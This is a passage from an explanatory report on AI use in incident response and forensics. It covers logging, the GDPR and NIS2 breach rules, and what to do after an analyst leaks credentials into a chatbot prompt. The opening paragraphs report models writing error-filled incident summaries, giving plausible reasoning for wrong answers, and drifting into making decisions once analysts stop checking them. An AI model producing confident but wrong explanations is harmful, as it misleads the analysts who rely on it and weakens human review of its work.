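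Banstola and colleagues describe an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written entirely by a model often omitted critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts and the model produced together saved effort and were easier to read. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that two-thirds of practitioners in the SANS survey on AI said AI guidance had misled them at least once.

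Analysts know they should check a model's answers, but they get out of the habit. A manager told Thurner and colleagues that people who get good answers skip one review, then another, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. Asking the model to explain itself offers limited protection, because models can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer, as an engineer in the same study observed.

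People also have less to verify when a connector returns a finished answer, such as an account's group membership, because an examiner can test the connector's code separately from the model.

### Two frameworks from SANS

In 2026 SANS published separate frameworks for using AI in digital forensics and in incident response. SANS says Heather Barnhart, its curriculum lead for both subjects, developed them. The forensics framework follows the best practices of the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), and the incident response framework follows version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Both give a human the final say at every phase.

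The SANS forensic framework divides an investigation into identification, collection and preservation, triage, examination and analysis, validation, and reporting. It rates AI in each phase as recommended, optional or never to be used, according to Cyber Triage's *SANS vs SKL*. Cyber Triage has its own scheme for deciding what to validate. It considers the two complementary and finds the SANS framework more useful for fitting AI into an investigator's process. Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, September 02 2026* (2026) reports that a second stage, covering case types and scenarios, is in development.

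SANS treats the disciplines separately because they tolerate different risks. Responders need to know quickly what happened and won't have to account for every byte. Forensic examiners have to validate every source file, so many expect AI to add work. The Hacker News article concludes that a policy written for one group will not work for the other.

The distinction is sound, but evidence used in one discipline may later be needed in the other. At 03:20 the model in the invented case identifies *m.keller* as the first compromised account, and an administrator locks it after a quick look at two log lines. If the answer is wrong, Keller would lose a morning's work. Six months later, the firm's insurer disputes the date of the intrusion, and the same answer needs forensic proof. Responders can validate less on the night, provided that they record as much as an examiner would. Software can capture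 hashes and versions during the work, but nobody can reliably recreate them afterwards.

### The Justice Department's memo

On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a guidance memo on companies that use AI. Robinson reports that prosecutors are to assess whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did, what warnings they had, and what the system did. The memo's sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

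Blanche gave zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should test by asking whether it was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. The memo creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular method of keeping records. It supplements existing guidance on judging corporate compliance programmes, so it matters to a company under federal investigation, but a European engineering firm with no American business may never encounter it. Blanche also wrote that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves show that controls work, which is another reason to rehearse those controls.

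Privacy conflicts with record-keeping when the provider keeps no copy, because a prosecutor may later ask for an account that the copy would have supported. Robinson's points to watch include how retention choices made for privacy reasons are treated.

But giving up ZDR would do little to satisfy the prosecutor. Under ordinary terms, the provider usually deletes its copy after about 30 days, and many investigations start later than that. The copy also wouldn't show who approved the prompt or whether anyone checked the answer, which only the customer can record. The GDPR is another reason for the customer to keep its own records, since Article 5(2) requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply. ZDR with a good local log is therefore easier to defend to either authority than 30-day storage with no log.

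### A local log with its own deletion date

The log works best if the firm separates the facts it needs for years from the text it should delete soon. A small register holds the times, names, model versions, hashes, approvals and verification notes. The prompts and outputs go into an encrypted store with a different key for each case. The client keeps the table that links codes to real names.

The firm can model its register on Iavich and Iashvili's test SOC, which recorded each access to its data in storage that nobody could rewrite. Every day the system combined the hashes of all entries into a single value, called a Merkle hash, so that a later change to any entry would show. In this synthetic test, the share of activity that auditors could observe rose from 41% to 93%. The register should not include prompts, because nobody could delete a password or health detail that ended up in it.

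Suppose the response firm delivers its final report on day 60 and has agreed to delete the text 90 days later. On day 150 it destroys the case key, which also makes any copies in backups unreadable. It keeps the register for three years. These periods are examples, and the firm should base its own on its contracts and the time limits for likely claims. Iavich and Iashvili's 84-day limit for detailed logs is a useful comparison for routine monitoring, but court cases last longer. If the firm expects a lawsuit or learns of an investigation, someone must be able to suspend deletion for that case at once.

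After day 150, an examiner can still use the register to check what the analyst sent, if the client has kept the original log and the coding table. The examiner can repeat the recorded search, apply the same codes and compare the result's hash with the stored one. A match proves which 200 events the analyst sent. The examiner cannot regenerate the model's answer, so the final report should include any output that supports a finding.

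A promise to destroy all copies at the end of the job covers this log too. The simplest solution is for the response firm to give the client the encrypted store with the final report and keep only the register, since the client is the controller and has the better reason to hold the text.

Until then, the log is another place secrets can leak from, including any credential the scanner missed. Like other stored prompts, it should be kept outside the network under investigation, and very few people should be able to read it. Iavich and Iashvili let about 18% of analysts see raw logs, and fewer than that need access to a prompt log. If a lawyer is directing the work, they should also decide where the log goes, since an opposing party may ask for it.

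Careless logging also creates extra copies of sensitive data. In the invented case, the agent's software resends earlier results with each request, so a gateway that saves every request whole stores six and a half times as much evidence as the twelve searches returned. If the gateway stores each result once and uses its hash to refer to it in the saved requests, a password from the second search is stored in one place instead of eleven, and someone can remove it.

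The log also contains personal data about the analysts, including when they worked, what they did not know and how often a colleague corrected them. The employer should tell analysts about the log in advance, consult the works council where the law requires it, and keep the log out of performance reviews. Analysts who expect a manager to count their basic questions have another reason to ask them on a private phone.

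## Responding when sensitive evidence has already been sent

Even with good rules, an analyst will sometimes paste the wrong extract or attach the wrong file. The harm depends largely on what the analyst does in the next hour, and some legal deadlines may start during that time.

### What to do, in order

The analyst should first stop the conversation or the agent, because the software resends the earlier text with each new message. After that:

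1. Revoke every live credential in the prompt, since thieves may try a leaked key within hours. Changing a password often leaves existing sessions open, so an administrator has to end those too. Someone should then search the logs for any use of the credential since the analyst sent it, including any new accounts or keys that a thief created with it.
2. Save a record of what the analyst sent. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, lists prompts, outputs, session context, agent memory and tool-call history as evidence that a company can lose if it does not capture them in time. The copy belongs in the encrypted case store. Pasting it into a ticket or an e-mail would spread the secrets further.
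3. Identify the account and every recipient. The record should give the account's owner, whether it is a consumer or business account, and whether its settings allow training. It should also name each gateway, reseller, cloud platform, connector and browser extension that handled the text.
4. Ask each recipient to delete its copy.
5. Tell the client and the lawyers, who will check what the NDA, any embargo and any sharing labels require. This should not wait for the provider's reply about deletion. If the credentials belong to the client, the first call has to happen during step 1, because only the client's administrators can revoke them.

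Once a firm has sent a credential to an outside company, the risk of leaving it active usually outweighs the benefit of not alerting the intruder.

Hengesbaugh advises companies to add AI incidents to their existing response plan instead of writing a separate one. This is easy for an incident response firm, which already has an on-call list and its lawyers' phone numbers.

### What a deletion request can achieve

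A successful deletion request removes the stored prompt from the provider's systems, which protects it from later theft and snooping by employees. A request made early enough may also keep the text out of training. Dated written confirmation of the deletion is useful evidence for a regulator or client.

Deleting the evidence cannot retrieve copies that have already been stolen or undo the effects of training a model on it. Other companies that the evidence passed through need separate deletion requests. The provider may also refuse to delete text it is keeping for a safety investigation or a court order.

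The firm's power to demand deletion depends on the account. Under a business contract, the firm can instruct the provider, as its data processor, to delete the data. With a personal account, the contract is between the analyst and the provider, and the GDPR's right to erasure belongs to the people whose data was sent, so the firm may have no direct claim. The analyst has to make the request. Deleting the conversation may not be enough, because some chatbots save facts about the user in a separate memory, and the analyst may also need to revoke any link shared with a colleague.

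The analyst should save the record before deleting anything. Otherwise the firm may never find out which 300 customers' data was in the prompt.

### The CISA documents

In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were reportedly marked "For Official Use Only". The uploads set off internal security alerts and a Department of Homeland Security review, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*.

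CISA replied that Gottumukkala had a temporary exception and last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025. Officials had said the alerts came in August. CISA's statement contradicts the officials' timeline but doesn't disprove it, although IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* treats it as disproof. The ChatGPT account's history, with the time of each upload, would show which timeline is right.

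The review's findings do not appear to be public. In a letter of 5 February, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for an unredacted copy of the review, a list of every uploaded document, and the guidance that came with the exception. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. About six months had passed by then, so a removal request prompted by the letter would have come far too late to prevent most of the possible harm. The case shows that permission to use a tool does not settle which documents may be uploaded to it, though it does not show that anyone misused the documents.

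### When the mistake is a personal data breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. The definition does not require an intrusion, and regulators treat an e-mail sent to the wrong address as a breach. Sending personal data in a prompt to a company not authorised to receive it is much the same.

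A prompt can be unlawful without being a breach. If the client authorised a provider to receive log extracts and the analyst sent 2,000 events when 200 would have been enough, the firm has probably broken the data minimisation rule without disclosing anything to an unauthorised recipient. If the client's instructions excluded customer addresses and the analyst sent them anyway, the disclosure was unauthorised, and the firm should treat it as a breach.

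Disclosing a credential that is not personal data, such as a backup program's key, is not in itself a personal data breach, but it becomes one if somebody uses the key to open customer records. This is another reason to search the logs, since the firm cannot rule out such access without them.

Under Article 33, the controller has 72 hours to notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If it notifies the regulator later, it must explain the delay. It may send the details in stages. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it does not report. If the risk to the people affected is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them without undue delay.

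According to the EDPB's guidelines on breach notification, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. Someone who can reread the prompt will be reasonably certain almost immediately. The 72-hour notification period applies to controllers, while a processor must tell the controller without undue delay. The EDPB considers the controller aware once the processor informs it.

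### Three versions of the mistake

Suppose that in each version an analyst at the response firm sent the data, which include the 300 customer addresses and the five live credentials.

| | An authorised provider received too much | A consumer account received the data | A provider later reports its own breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a personal data breach? | Yes, if the client's instructions excluded the data | Yes | Yes, if outsiders reached the prompt |
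| Notice to the regulator | Usually not due, but the client must record the breach | Usually due | Usually due |
| Notice to individuals | Not due | Usually not due, unless someone used a credential to reach their data | Due if a stolen password still works or opened personal records; borderline for addresses alone |
| What the processor must do | The response firm tells the client without undue delay after noticing | The same | The provider tells the response firm, which tells the client, each without undue delay |
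| When the client's 72 hours start | When the response firm tells it | The same | When the response firm passes on the provider's report |

The answers in the first column are based on the EDPB's concept of a trusted recipient. If the recipient is bound by contract and can be trusted to delete the data, harm may be unlikely, although a breach has still happened. This argument is weaker if the provider's staff have already read the prompt.

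The law makes notification the default, and with the consumer account the firm has no contract to rely on. If the account allowed training, the firm also does not know where the data will end up. Some lawyers would still extend the argument above to this account, because an established AI company is unlikely to send false invoices to 300 customers. The firm could reasonably decide against notifying if the provider confirmed in writing, within the 72 hours, that it had deleted the text and not trained on it, but few firms should count on getting that confirmation over a weekend. The response firm should also ask its lawyer whether choosing an unapproved account made it a controller with its own 72-hour deadline.

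When a breach happens at the provider, each company's delay in reporting it adds to the total. Suppose the provider discovers a theft at noon on Monday and takes the full 48 hours that Anthropic's addendum allows. The response firm hears at noon on Wednesday and takes another 12 hours to tell its client, the engineering firm. The engineering firm's 72-hour deadline then falls at midnight on Saturday, 132 hours after the discovery. The law may permit this, but the thieves will have had the data for at least five and a half days, so the response firm's contract should require it to pass on a breach report within a few hours.

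### Deadlines under NIS2

The 24-hour, 72-hour and one-month deadlines under NIS2 apply only to organisations covered by the directive, and only to significant incidents. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation or considerable damage to others. In the 24-hour early warning, the organisation must say whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. It adds a first assessment of severity and impact in the 72-hour notification. If the incident is ongoing when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead.

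Mistakenly sending credentials in a prompt will seldom be a significant incident under NIS2 if the engineering firm revokes them quickly, but it may become one if someone uses any of them. The original intrusion may already have started the NIS2 reporting deadlines, in which case the firm can include the mistake in its next report. A NIS2 report doesn't replace the GDPR notice, which goes to the data protection authority.

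The response firm may also be covered as a managed security service provider. A 2024 EU regulation sets thresholds for these providers, including a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

### The proposal to relax breach notification

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would also change Article 33 by extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the regulator only if a breach is likely to cause a high risk (LexBlog, 2025). The EDPB would prepare a common template.

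The longer deadline may matter little. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects first notices to remain very general, with details following later, as they do now. The higher threshold would matter more to investigators. In the second version above, the engineering firm would probably not have to notify the regulator unless someone had used a credential, but it would still need to assess the risk to decide whether notification was required.

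The Council's October position also proposes a 96-hour deadline for reporting breaches and revisits which ones must be reported, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The Commission had wanted organisations to report incidents through one EU-level portal. White reports that the Council prefers an entry point in each member state, and The Brussels Times adds that an EU-level information point would accompany these.

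These proposals are not law. *Digital Omnibus*, a December news item from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's negotiations have paused because its largest group, the EPP, is divided. Firms should therefore plan for the current 72-hour deadline and the lower notification threshold.

### The invented case, hour by hour

Suppose the analyst uses a personal chatbot account early on a Friday morning.

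| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 03:10 | The analyst pastes a raw extract with five live credentials and 300 customer addresses |
| 03:25 | The analyst notices, stops the conversation and rings the lead investigator. The response firm must now tell its client without undue delay |
| 03:40 | The lead rings the engineering firm's approver and asks for the credentials to be revoked. The engineering firm is now aware, so its 72 hours end on Monday at 03:40 |
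| 04:10 | Administrators have disabled all five credentials and ended the open sessions |
| 04:30 | The analyst exports the conversation and notes the account's settings. The lead stores both with a hash |
| 05:00 | The analyst deletes the conversation and any saved memory, switches off training and sends the provider a written request |
| 07:00 | The SOC finishes searching the logs and finds no unexplained use of the credentials since 03:10 |
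| 09:00 | Lawyers for both companies review the contracts. The engineering firm starts its written risk assessment |
| Saturday 12:00 | The provider has not replied, so the engineering firm decides to notify |
| Sunday 15:00 | The engineering firm sends the regulator a first notice, with about 12 hours to spare |
| The following weeks | The engineering firm adds the provider's answer and closes the entry in its breach register |

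The credentials remained usable for an hour after the analyst sent them. The prompt alone does not require the engineering firm to notify the 300 customers, although the original intrusion may. The firm should notify the five account or system owners straight away, since anyone who used the same password elsewhere needs to change it there too.

Suppose the search at 07:00 finds that someone used the backup key at 03:55 from an unknown address. The firm may never learn whether the key leaked through the prompt or the original intruder already had it, but its duties are the same either way. If the key opened customer records, Article 34 notices are probably due. If NIS2 covers the firm and the incident is significant, the early warning is due by 07:00 on Saturday and the notification by 07:00 on Monday.

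### Drafting the notice with a model

Much of the work of writing a breach notice is translating technical findings into the regulator's form. *Accelerating Incident Response*, by Arrus, Di Gisi and colleagues, describes a system that drafts part of the Italian regulator's form from traces of a malicious program. It handles Linux programs for ARM processors, which are common in cameras, routers and similar devices.

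A classifier first examines the program's structure, without running it, and predicts whether it steals data. If it predicts theft, the system runs the program in a sealed environment that imitates the internet and records every system call and network packet. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses these records to fill in fixed fields that match three sections of the form. A person checks the draft and submits the notice.

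The researchers trained the classifier on three-quarters of a set of 1,024 malicious programs, half of them data stealers, and tested it on the remaining 256. It classified 96.7% of the test programs correctly and found 97.2% of the data stealers, which means it missed about four. A program it misses never reaches the drafting stage. Because every program in the set was malicious, the test did not measure how the classifier would treat harmless software.

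The evidence for the drafting is much weaker. The paper analyzes one malware sample, which renamed itself to look like part of a video recorder and probed more than 100 outside addresses for a way in. The researchers did not compare the system's speed with a person's or grade the drafts for accuracy, so their claim that it greatly reduces preparation time is plausible but untested. They acknowledge that malware can disguise its code or behave harmlessly when it detects a sealed environment.

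A more basic limit is that the sealed environment holds none of the victim's customer records. The traces can show that a program copies files, but not whose files it copied, so the number of people affected has to come from the victim's own logs. For a mistaken prompt, the saved conversation already contains most of the facts needed for the form, and an ordinary template would be enough.

The system also sends its traces, which may contain the victim's passwords, to a hosted model. A response firm that used it unchanged would need its client's authorisation first. Otherwise, the firm could send sensitive evidence without permission again while reporting the first disclosure. A model the firm runs itself could probably fill in the same fields.
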